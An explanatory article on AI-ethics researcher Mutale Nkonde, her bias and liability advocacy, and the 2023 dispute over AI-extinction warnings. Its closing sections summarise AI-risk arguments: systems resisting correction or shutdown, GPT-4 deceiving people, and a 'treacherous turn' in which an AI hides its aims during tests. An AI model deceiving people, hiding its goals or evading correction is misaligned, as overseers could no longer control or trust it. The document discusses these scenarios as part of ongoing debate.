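# Mutale Nkonde and the argument that talk of AI extinction diverts attention from present harms

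## Who is Mutale Nkonde, and what was the dispute of 2023 about?

Mutale Nkonde is an AI policy researcher and the founder of AI for the People, a nonprofit organisation that campaigns against racial bias in automated systems. She mainly works on algorithmic bias, in which an automated system systematically makes errors about a group of people or puts them at a disadvantage. This work places her close to one side of a dispute that became widely known in 2023. That spring, thousands of scientists, executives and others signed two public warnings about advanced AI, the second about human extinction. Critics, many from Nkonde's field, replied that such warnings drew attention away from people whom AI systems were already harming.

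### Nkonde's career

Nkonde comes from Zambia, grew up in the United Kingdom and began as a broadcast journalist. She produced long documentaries on contemporary Black British culture at the BBC, according to the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study's profile *Mutale Nkonde*. She has degrees in sociology from Leeds Metropolitan University and in American studies from Columbia University.

Mutale Nkonde began her policy advocacy in Congress in 2017, according to the Critical Race Digital Studies profile *Mutale Nkonde*. Over the next few years she held fellowships at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, and at Harvard, Stanford and Notre Dame. She also advised the office of Yvette Clarke, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, and was part of the team behind three bills. The Deep Fakes Accountability Act dealt with fabricated video and audio, and the No Biometric Barriers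 to Housing Act dealt with face recognition and similar technology in public housing. She became the lead advocate for the third, the Algorithmic Accountability Act.

That bill would require large companies to carry out impact assessments, which document whom a system may harm, and how, before or during its use. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation that supports the bill, lists education, employment, health care and housing among the decisions it would cover. A bank that used software to screen loan applicants, for instance, would have to study the software's effects on them. The Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke says the current version would also give consumers more information about when and how companies use such systems. Clarke and her allies first introduced the bill in 2019 and have reintroduced it several times, most recently in 2025, but it has not become law. The 2025 House version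 has 31 Democratic sponsors and no Republican ones. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) shows no action on it since its referral to the Committee on Energy and Commerce on 19 September 2025. The Oxford Internet Institute's profile *Mutale Nkonde* credits the campaign with some wording on impact assessments in a 2022 data privacy bill.

Critical Race Digital Studies dates the start of AI for the People to March 2020, while the Oxford Internet Institute treats the campaign for the 2019 bill as the organisation's launch. In its early years, AI for the People used journalism, television, music and film to challenge the assumption that machine learning is socially neutral. It later moved towards advising institutions, including the Biden White House. In 2025, according to Salzburg Global's profile *Mutale Nkonde*, it took up shareholder activism and voted for a proposal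 that Microsoft study misinformation in its generative AI models.

Nkonde joined TikTok's content moderation advisory council in 2020 and testified before a House committee in support of the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2022. In 2023 she took part in one of Senator Chuck Schumer's AI panels, which was about privacy and liability, according to HOPE Global Forums' *Mutale Nkonde*. The Oxford Internet Institute made her a visiting policy fellow that October, some months after both warnings came out. She is writing a doctorate at Cambridge on how far-right narratives pass from white to Black communities.

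In its *Retraction note* of December 2021, the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review withdrew a paper by Nkonde and nine co-authors about Twitter users of the hashtag ADOS (American Descendants of Slavery). Two reviews had found that the data did not support the paper's main conclusions, and the journal admitted its own editorial failure. In a letter five days earlier, Nkonde (2021) had objected that the journal was giving in to a coordinated campaign against the paper's Black authors and had never answered their replies to its questions.

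### Two kinds of harm and two fields

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Public argument about AI mostly concerns the first half of that definition. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, observe that philosophers also count permanent collapse and inescapable dystopia, but they settle on extinction as the primary meaning because the debate does. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the first of the two warnings.)

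They describe two routes by which AI might lead there. On one, people misuse AI or have accidents with it, for example by using it to design a pathogen deadlier than any in nature. The other route, more prominent in the literature, runs through AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. It has several steps:

- It is hard to specify exactly what people want a system to do, so a powerful system may end up with a goal that differs from the intended one.
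- Staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so such a system would probably do both.
- If AI can improve its own abilities, and each improvement makes the next one easier, it might pass human ability quickly.
- People who then noticed the mistake might be unable to correct the system or switch it off.

Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, wrongful arrest and loss of privacy. People usually argue about how common these harms are, who suffers them and who should be held responsible, and seldom about whether they could happen at all.

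Each kind of harm gets most of its attention from a different research field. Research and advocacy in AI ethics focus mainly on fairness, rights and accountability in existing AI systems, while in AI safety they focus largely on keeping very capable AI systems under control and preventing catastrophe. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to philosophical writing on superintelligence by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. The two traditions tend to explain failure differently. If a hiring program rejected too many Black applicants, a safety researcher would be inclined to look for a badly specified objective, while someone in AI ethics would more likely ask whose past decisions the program learned from and whose interests the objective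 served.

In practice, AI ethics and AI safety share a good deal. Model cards, for example, are short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it performs, including for different groups of people. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, place them among the auditing methods that AI ethics has developed, and find similar methods in AI safety, such as the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. An example from AI safety is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Safety researchers use autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal activity in a simpler form, to pick out the concepts a model uses, and ethics researchers use them to look for bias in how a model represents people.

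Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety are further apart than their methods are. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that about 83 per cent of co-author links stayed within one field. That figure may slightly overstate the separation, since by the same study's keyword count about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the texts of a collection of 3,555 papers. Of those they could classify, some 95 per cent did not engage in any depth with the other field or with the tension between the two. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's framing outright, making up 1.48 per cent of the ethics collection and 0.34 per cent of the safety collection. The exact percentages call for some caution, because a language model sorted the papers, and the two researchers, who checked the rare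 categories by hand, changed some of their own scores after reading the model's reasons. Still, open hostility is plainly rare in the research literature. Swoboda and colleagues likewise found the case against worrying about extinction mainly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media, with little academic treatment. The dispute of 2023 took place mostly in public, and the two warnings did much to start it.

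### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit organisation, founded in 2014, that works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. The institute said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to the pause quickly.

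During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would check compliance. Systems that followed the rules should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt." Work on less powerful systems and use of products already on the market could continue. The letter did not explain how to tell whether a future system would be more powerful than GPT-4. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which the institute published on 31 March, suggested a threshold based on the amount of computation in a training run.

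In the letter, the institute also proposed a longer list of measures for governments. It wanted dedicated AI regulators, tracking of very capable systems and the computing power behind them, and watermarks to help people tell real material from synthetic. It also asked for auditing and certification, legal liability for harm caused by AI, public money for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption. Much of this would have applied to ordinary commercial AI as well as to the giant models in the letter's title.

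Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and the institute counted 27,565 by 5 May. The best known were Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations had advised the institute's staff on the text. Other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. The early list was unreliable because the letter leaked onto social media before its release and someone added false names. The institute later vouched for the names at the top.

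Several signatories worked in ethics rather than safety, including Danielle Allen, who directed Harvard's centre for ethics, and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol. Roytburg and Miller take the broad support for the pause as a sign that both fields object to unconstrained AI development. The published selection of prominent signatories includes three DeepMind researchers but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the companies whose work a pause would have stopped.

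The body of the letter does not contain the words "bias," "discrimination" or "race" (in the sense of ethnicity), and its list of eight qualities that developers should improve in their systems, from accuracy to loyalty, omits fairness. Its four opening questions concern propaganda, the loss of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation. The first two are fairly near-term concerns, so the letter is not only about the distant future. Auditing and liability can be used against discrimination, and an impact assessment is similar to an audit, but the letter does not connect these measures to discrimination.

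The subject does come up in the notes. The first note cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" as evidence that AI poses profound risks. That 2021 paper, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, warned, among other things, that large language models absorb prejudice from their training text. The institute went further in its question-and-answer page of 31 March. Asked whether it was unconcerned about present harms, it answered "Absolutely not," listed discrimination and bias first among such harms, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. It also noted that these answers did not necessarily reflect the views of the signatories, who had signed only the letter.

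### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, released a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*. In its single sentence of 22 words, the signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

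That day, Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed. That was far fewer than had signed the letter, but they included the heads of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Russell signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. The center noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed. Here too the fields were not clearly divided. Marian Rogers Croak, who led Google's center for responsible AI, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later co-wrote the 2026 study of the rift between ethics and safety, both signed.

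The statement deliberately contains no request for a pause, a law or a budget, and nothing on who should act. In a short preamble, the center explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern. Because the statement proposed no policy, a company head and a critic of that company could both sign it.

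The statement was also too short to mention discrimination or any other harm that AI was already causing. The preamble refers in general terms to a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks." In one sentence of the press release, the center called it crucial to address the harms "already being felt across the world," but the rest of the text was about extinction. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, gave malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as examples of immediate risks. Bender responded the same day with a tweet accusing the signatories of pointing at a monster to distract people from their own practices.

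### The diversion argument

The diversion argument is that attention to existential risk takes attention, money or lawmaking away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a version of it from the press and call it the "Distraction Argument." According to this version, talk of a future catastrophe mainly benefits technology companies and policymakers, and weakens efforts to regulate the AI already in use.

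## What has Nkonde herself said, and has her position changed?

Nkonde has made no known public statement about human extinction from AI. In early 2023 she wrote two articles about ChatGPT, and that November she submitted *AI for the People Remarks on AI Liability* to a Senate forum. She does not mention extinction, a pause in AI development, Geoffrey Hinton or Sam Altman in any of the three texts, and she does not make the diversion argument in them either. She is also not known to have signed either of the 2023 warnings. She seems to be associated with the diversion argument because of her field and her priorities.

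The timing explains part of the silence, because both of Nkonde's articles appeared before the date on the pause letter and could not have been responses to it. Ms. Magazine published *ChatGPT* (2023) on 22 February, a month before that date, and *ChatGPT: New AI tool, old racism and bias?* (2023) was on the news site Mashable by 20 March, two days before it. A likelier place for a remark is a broadcast about generative AI that Nkonde recorded with the radio host Karen Hunter, which TheHub.news presented in *Should We Be Worried About the Sudden Arrival of ChatGPT?* (2023) on 2 April, a few days after the letter became news. Nkonde comments on AI fairly often on air, so she may have said something in passing that never reached print.

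### The articles on ChatGPT

Both articles draw on an earlier appearance on Hunter's show. Hunter had asked ChatGPT how the blues singer Bessie Smith influenced the gospel singer Mahalia Jackson. As Nkonde tells it in Ms. Magazine, the chatbot wrote a short biography of each woman but replied that there was "no concrete evidence" of a direct influence. Hunter objected that Jackson used to listen to Smith's records while cleaning floors.

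Nkonde traces the answer to the people who write about music. A language model learns statistical patterns from text, so it can reproduce a connection only if enough people have written about it. Nkonde argues that to write widely about Smith's influence, musicologists would have had to acknowledge that a Black woman had the power to shape white people's behaviour and American culture at large. Instead they played down her contribution, which left OpenAI's engineers with little material on it. Nkonde calls the result "misogynoir," the media scholar Moya Bailey's term for prejudice directed specifically at Black women. On this account, nobody at OpenAI needs to have intended the omission, because the company wants as much text as it can get and the gap is already in that text.

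The general mechanism is sound, but the Bessie Smith case is weak evidence for it because it is a single exchange with no comparison. To show that race and sex were responsible, someone would have to ask ChatGPT similar questions about pairs of white or male musicians and find that it did better on them. Nkonde's own account also suggests that there was plenty of information about Smith. She reports that "Downhearted Blues," Smith's first single, sold 780,000 copies in its first year, and that Smith has three recordings in the Grammy Hall of Fame and a place in the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame. ChatGPT did produce a biography, but it failed to supply the link between two singers, and early chatbots were generally unreliable on questions of that kind. Nkonde is a little more careful in the Mashable article, which Dayton Weekly reprinted as *Could ChatGPT erase a legacy of Black excellence?*,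 where she writes only that the engineers "appear" to have had limited access to information about Smith's influence.

The Mashable article has a second musical example, arguably the better one. Beyoncé had won more Grammys than anyone else but never Record of the Year, and one voter had told Variety that the fanfare around her latest album was "too portentous." Nkonde asks the reader to imagine engineers assembling a dataset of the most successful artists of the early 21st century. If they gave heavy weight to that award, Beyoncé might drop out of the data. The voters' judgements would then enter the system through a measure of success that looks neutral, even if no text is missing. The same can happen when an employer trains a hiring program on past promotions.

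Nkonde's concern extends beyond music history because ChatGPT had reached 100 million users within two months and Microsoft planned to build it into its search engine, Bing. She argues that people expect a search engine to give them facts, but a language model predicts likely text without checking it. In Ms. Magazine she adds that people could use chatbots to spread lies about women. She cites as a precedent Gamergate, the long harassment campaign in the games industry that grew out of false claims about the developer Zoe Quinn. She also notes that the federal government did not regulate chatbots.

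She also connects the gaps in the data with the treatment of Black women in the technology industry. In the Mashable article, she describes meetings where people were surprised by her expertise, despite her fellowships and her work on legislation, and attributes this to a habit of seeing Black women as "diversity hires." Her account does not show how any particular model became biased, but it helps explain why her remedies are partly about who builds and tests AI.

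Nkonde's proposed remedies are modest. She wants developers to hire independent experts to carry out impact assessments that consider how historically marginalised groups would use the technology. OpenAI had released early versions to "trusted users" for testing, and she wants that pool to be more inclusive. She also wants engineers to make sure their datasets represent Black women and other marginalised people fairly, and she wants Congress to pass the Algorithmic Accountability Act. She does not propose stopping or slowing the development of language models, and she says in the Ms. article that she loves technology and enjoys seeing new applications reach the market.

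### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

The most serious example in the Mashable article comes from criminal justice. A judge in Colombia had already used ChatGPT in a ruling, which Nkonde calls a major concern for Black people. She compares this with COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. She writes that COMPAS predicted Black defendants would reoffend at higher rates than white ones.

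Nkonde gives no figures. The best-known figures come from ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation. In 2016 it compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with what the defendants did over the next two years. ProPublica counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend within two years | 1,795 | 1,488 |
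| Of these, had a medium or high score | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Had a medium or high score, in total | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of these, reoffended within two years | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

ProPublica based its case on the second row, which gives the false-positive rate, the share of people who did not go on to reoffend but whom COMPAS had labelled risky. That rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the fair comparison was the one in the last row. A judge looking at a medium or high score wants to know how likely it is to be right, and that likelihood was about the same for both groups.

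Both sides had calculated correctly. Among both Black and white defendants, roughly four in ten medium and high scores were mistaken. But COMPAS gave such scores to far more Black defendants, partly because a larger share of them reoffended on ProPublica's measure (51 per cent, against 39 per cent of white defendants). As a result, a larger share of the Black defendants who did not reoffend were wrongly given medium or high scores. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can have equal false-positive rates, equal rates of missed reoffenders and equally reliable warnings at the same time. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters most, because more accurate calculations cannot settle that question.

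Nkonde's wording is looser than ProPublica's finding. A higher predicted rate for Black defendants would not by itself show that COMPAS was biased, since the recorded rate was higher too. The gap in false positives is a stronger argument for bias. Her next remark is relevant to Northpointe's defence. She asks the reader to imagine a ruling that ChatGPT had written from New York arrest data of the "stop and frisk" era, when by her figure 90 per cent of the Black and brown men whom police stopped were innocent. COMPAS and its critics both measured "reoffending" by criminal records. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, more of its residents will acquire a record for the same behaviour, and a score can match the records equally well for both groups even if the records are skewed. ProPublica's comparison could not show how far that happened in Broward County.

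### The Senate statement of November 2023

Nkonde had a chance to put her case to senators on 8 November, when she spoke at the sixth of nine forums on AI held by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues. According to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), Schumer had decided that ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI and held the forums instead. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), he divided the meeting into an hour on privacy and an hour on liability, the question of who must pay when a product causes harm.

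Nkonde based her statement on US product liability law, which recognises three kinds of defect. A design defect exists in a product's plan before anyone makes it. A manufacturing defect arises during production. A marketing defect consists of poor instructions or a failure to warn buyers about a hidden danger. She aimed to find each kind in AI and to suggest how Congress could deal with it.

Her main point was that in 47 states, a person who sues over a design defect bears the burden of proving that it exists. This may be feasible with a ladder, which an expert can take apart, but customers of an AI system may never find out that a company has taken or misused their data, let alone how. Nkonde therefore wanted companies to look for problems first, by doing an impact assessment during testing and validation. Regulators could then spot privacy breaches and discrimination before a product went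 on sale.

Her example of a manufacturing defect was Fog Data Science, a company that buys smartphone location data and sells police forces subscriptions to a searchable database of it. She argued that police use of the database could amount to a search without a warrant, which the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts. Her remedy was data minimisation, a rule in the 2022 data privacy bill under which companies could gather only the information they need, so apps that didn't need users' locations would have none to sell.

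The example is a good illustration of harm from surplus data, but it does not fit the legal category well. In product liability law, a manufacturing defect usually means an item came out differently from its design, like a cracked bottle. Fog's database worked as the company intended, so the problem lay in the design, or in the absence of a law against the trade. A court would apply a different test to each of the three categories, and a claim under the wrong one could fail even if the injury was real.

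Her example of a marketing defect was the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had built it from internet material that included personal information and copyrighted work, and Nkonde said customers who bought such products might wrongly assume they had full rights to use them. She wanted a law requiring developers to ask permission for the data they used. In support, she cited the Supreme Court's May 2023 ruling against the Andy Warhol Foundation over Warhol's silkscreen of the musician Prince, which he had based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. She acknowledged that no such challenge to an AI product had yet succeeded. The ruling was also narrower than her use of it, since it concerned one licence to a magazine, not the copying of works to train software.

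The statement uses the phrase "AI safety" once, where Nkonde asked Congress to pay for a group of civil servants who could interpret companies' impact assessments and write "federal standards around AI safety." She wanted the assessments to cover how easily someone could compromise a system, whether it complied with discrimination law, and whether sensitive data such as health records needed encryption. This use of "safety" is much broader than the one common among people who worry about extinction, so the phrase is not evidence that she had moved towards their position.

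Her proposal, however, resembles the pause letter in that both would put some of the burden on developers before the damage is done. Nkonde wanted AI systems used in important decisions to meet federal standards before their makers were allowed to enter the US. The letter called for outside checks on AI systems, auditing, and liability for harm. The two differ over which systems to examine and what to look for.

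The forum's subject left room for longer-term concerns. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, who spoke the same day, told senators that liability was a critical tool for risks from AI systems "today and in the future" (Arnold 2023, *AI Insight Forum*). Nkonde spoke about harms that were already happening. Her choice is some evidence of her priorities, but she had only a few minutes to speak on privacy law and may have left out longer-term risks without thinking them unimportant.

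The organisers had set aside a separate forum for catastrophic risks. Digital Watch's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* lists it eighth, as "Safeguarding Against AI Risks." It took place on 6 December and covered what Schumer's office called doomsday scenarios. Nkonde was not on the list of participants, but this is no evidence that she refused to discuss the subject, because speakers attended by invitation and she had already spoken at another forum.

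### What the Algorithmic Accountability Act would require

Nkonde recommends this bill in both the Mashable article and the Senate statement, and it is the most concrete guide to what she wants. The version before Congress when she spoke dated from September 2023. It would require the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to write rules for companies above a certain size that use automated systems in "critical decisions," meaning those that seriously affect someone's access to things like jobs, loans, housing or health care.

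Under the bill, a large mortgage company that wanted to use software to screen loan applicants would have to describe how it had made these decisions before and why it wanted to automate them. (The bill would not cover banks, because they are outside the FTC's jurisdiction.) The company would consult people the software might affect, where possible, and record where the data came from. It would test how well the software worked, including whether it worked worse for applicants of a particular race, sex or age, and consider whether applicants could contest a decision. It would repeat these steps once the software was in use, and would have to try to remove or reduce any likely serious harm it found. Each year it would send the FTC a summary. The FTC would publish a general report on what it learned and a public register with limited information about each system, so that consumers and researchers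 could see where companies were using automation.

The mortgage company would not need the FTC's approval to launch the software. In this respect the bill is weaker than the arrangement Nkonde described to the senators, which included federal standards and required permission to enter the market. The bill also leaves most of the investigation to the company, which stands to lose from a bad result. This is presumably why she wanted civil servants who could read the assessments critically.

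The bill would probably not cover her two most memorable examples. A chatbot's answer about Bessie Smith is not a critical decision about anyone, so a company would not have to assess it. COMPAS affects people's liberty, but courts use it, and the FTC regulates businesses rather than public bodies. The bill is much better suited to landlords, employers and lenders other than banks. It would not deal with extinction directly either, though a government used to inspecting ordinary AI might be better prepared to inspect powerful AI.

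### Her record since 2023

Nkonde's work has changed, as AI for the People moved from cultural campaigning to advising institutions and then to shareholder activism. HOPE Global Forums, in an undated profile, calls the organisation a "Responsible AI Team that focuses on product policy," and Salzburg Global says the organisation's clients have included a United Nations project on business and technology.

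Nkonde's subjects have stayed much the same. In 2019 she argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that companies could gain a competitive advantage by offering fair and accurate AI. At a technology conference in 2023, she recalled that "everybody laughed at this", according to the business magazine *Worth*, but she was still making the business case, together with the case for regulation. In mid-2024 she gave an interview on racial bias in AI-generated images, which The VII Foundation published for photojournalists as *Artificial Intelligence and the Threat to the Real*. That year she also helped the Congressional Black Caucus, a group of Black members of Congress, to develop its AI policy platform. The Microsoft proposal that her organisation supported in 2025 was about misinformation from generative AI, which she had warned about in *Ms.* two years earlier. Her doctoral research, on how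 far-right narratives spread, is on a related subject.

Her method has changed, but we can infer little from that about her view of existential risk, because there is no earlier statement to compare with a later one. She may think extinction is a fantasy, or a real danger that others are better placed to work on, or she may have no settled opinion, and a career spent on algorithmic bias is compatible with any of these.

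In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all mental tasks, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. It is unclear whether Nkonde signed. A signature alone would not show that her position had changed, because the institute cited lost civil liberties and economic disempowerment as well as extinction, and someone who cared only about the first two could have signed.

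## How does the diversion argument work, and what do its opponents answer?

Nkonde has not made the diversion argument in any known text, so most of it has to come from other people. It runs in five steps:

1. AI systems already harm people, and they harm some groups more than others.
2. Scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity are speculative.
3. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited.
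4. Talk of extinction takes these resources away from present harms.
5. Policymakers should therefore put present harms first.

Nkonde's own texts support the claim that AI does unequal harm now. Her choice of work fits the conclusion that lawmakers should rank present harms above extinction, but she has not argued for it. The three steps between the claim and the conclusion come only from others.

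### The harms that AI already causes

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, did some of the best-known work on unequal harm. As a student she found that face-detection software missed her dark-skinned face but picked up a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru then tested programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent of the time and about lighter-skinned men 0.8 per cent of the time, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). This was partly because the developers had trained them on too few dark faces.

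Police use face recognition for a different task, matching a suspect's picture to a name, but mistakes can put people in jail. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020. They also held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours after a false match. Buolamwini calls people whom AI systems have harmed "the excoded." In The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023), she also lists the false arrests of Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid. These cases don't show how common such arrests are, but the argument depends only on their having happened.

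People who worry about extinction mostly accept this step. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, two AI researchers who helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures, give their own example in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. The Dutch tax authority used AI-generated risk profiles to falsely accuse families of fraud, and its demands for repayment pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty.

### The critics' letters of 2023

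The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," and four of that paper's authors, Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected within days. They published their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded. They attribute the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it, and ask regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

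PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the reply at length. The four authors agreed with some of the pause letter's proposals but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They were more worried about companies that exploit workers and take data without permission, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed the race to build larger models on the profit motive and denied that it was inevitable. They state the diversion claim most plainly in a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduces, where they call it dangerous to "distract ourselves" with an imagined utopia or apocalypse. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell as saying that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have."

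A second letter, Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023), followed on 8 May, after Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to warn about AI and told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existential" than his own. Sixteen women and non-binary experts signed it, including Gebru and Safiya Noble, who had written a book on racism in search engines, but not Nkonde or Buolamwini.

The signatories complained mainly that journalists had let technology executives define the risks for too long, and that people treated the signatories' warnings as negligible because these concerned "real and present danger and not science fiction." They asked reporters and policymakers to consult a wider range of experts. In a press release, Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023), the organisers mentioned that the heads of Google and Microsoft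 had been guests at a White House meeting on AI the week before.

The signatories also stretched the word "existential" to cover refugees losing the right to asylum because of racism in border management, and people losing access to financial services because of biased software. Such a loss can ruin a life, but it is different from the end of humanity, and someone could think both are serious. Swoboda and colleagues similarly object that Buolamwini's book *Unmasking AI* does not clearly separate lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence. They also find that people who fear extinction often use "catastrophic," "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably.

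### Nkonde's ties to these critics

Nkonde's documented ties to Gebru and Buolamwini are limited. In December 2020 Gebru lost her job at Google after a dispute over the Stochastic Parrots paper, though Google maintains that she resigned. Nkonde told the *New York Times* that the firing showed Black women who wanted to work in the field were "not welcome in Silicon Valley" (Metz and Wakabayashi, 2020). Dorsey (2020) profiled all three women in the same *Essence* article, *These Black Women Are Fighting For Justice*.

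Nkonde and Buolamwini also took the same side in a dispute in Brooklyn, where a landlord wanted tenants to use face recognition to enter their homes. Nkonde worked on the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act and wrote about face recognition in Brooklyn in *Automated Anti-Blackness* (Nkonde, 2020). Buolamwini became involved through a group that worked with the tenants and wanted an expert to write to the court, as she recounts in *Connecting global conversations on ethical AI*, an Institute for Ethics in AI podcast recorded in 2025. There is no sign that she and Nkonde worked on the dispute together.

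Nkonde's approach differs from Gebru's in particular. Gebru and her co-authors blame the profit motive, while Nkonde has told companies since 2019 that fairness can give them a competitive advantage. Nkonde also concentrates on product law and impact assessments, and says less about the workers who label data and moderate content. The DAIR reply should therefore not be read as a statement of her views.

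### Is extinction speculative?

Critics who call extinction speculative sometimes mean that it is improbable and sometimes that nobody has direct evidence for it. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that it is improbable because a superintelligent system would run into physical limits and people would have several chances to stop it on the way. Swoboda and colleagues set out the reasoning in more detail. The system would at first depend on people for energy and computer chips, so it would have a reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, which people could decline to build.

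Swoboda and colleagues doubt that these later checkpoints would work. A superintelligence would by definition be far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it might get the resources it needed by trading on financial markets or manipulating someone. They are more confident in the earliest checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system, and they read the pause letter as an attempt to use it. Their reply works only if a system that capable is possible, and defining superintelligence does not show that it is.

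Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, tries to fill that gap. Häggström, a mathematician who sympathizes with AI safety, bases the case on three claims: that people can build a machine vastly better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control, that they could do so fairly soon, and that its goals may clash with ours unless we take great care. The first claim seems the strongest. Evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, and it would be odd if the result were the best possible design. Häggström concedes that the timing is very uncertain and that nobody has proved the claim about goals, but complains that critics rarely explain which claim they reject.

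Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Bender argue in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that language models produce fluent text but don't understand it and can't reason, and that all-powerful rogue machines are a fantasy.

A similar claim about GPT-4 rested on a long list of its reasoning mistakes, and Häggström replies that people make such mistakes too. Häggström also argues that a dangerous system would not need a robot body, because it could deceive or manipulate people into acting for it. Häggström says this is why OpenAI made persuasion one of the four main categories in its programme for monitoring dangerous abilities.

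By 2024 there were some early signs of that skill. Häggström cites two much-discussed examples with GPT-4, one involving a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to block automated programs) and the other insider trading. They are evidence that a language model can deceive people, but Häggström grants that they were isolated and relatively harmless. Deceiving one person takes far less skill than defeating every human attempt to regain control. The worry is that a larger model might begin to deceive people systematically in pursuit of a hidden goal.

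Tests might not reveal such a goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn," in which an AI hides its aims or abilities until it is strong enough to overpower people. If that is possible, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of safety. But the idea also makes the danger hard to disprove, because a harmless system and a hostile one hiding its aims would behave the same way in tests.

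Häggström adds that the leading laboratories wanted to solve the problem of giving AI the right goals, but that nobody had presented a convincing plan by mid-2024. The lack of a plan is a reason for caution, but it does not show that a catastrophe is likely. Extinction remains speculative because nobody has direct evidence for it, but that does not settle how probable it is.

A speculative danger can also deserve attention. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told Reuters that it was sensible to consider "black swan" events, which seem unlikely but would be devastating. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected loss is 8 million lives, far more than any plausible count of deaths from biased software. If the chance is 1 in a billion, the expected loss is eight lives. There are no past cases from which to estimate the true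 probability, so the result depends mostly on the probability one guesses.

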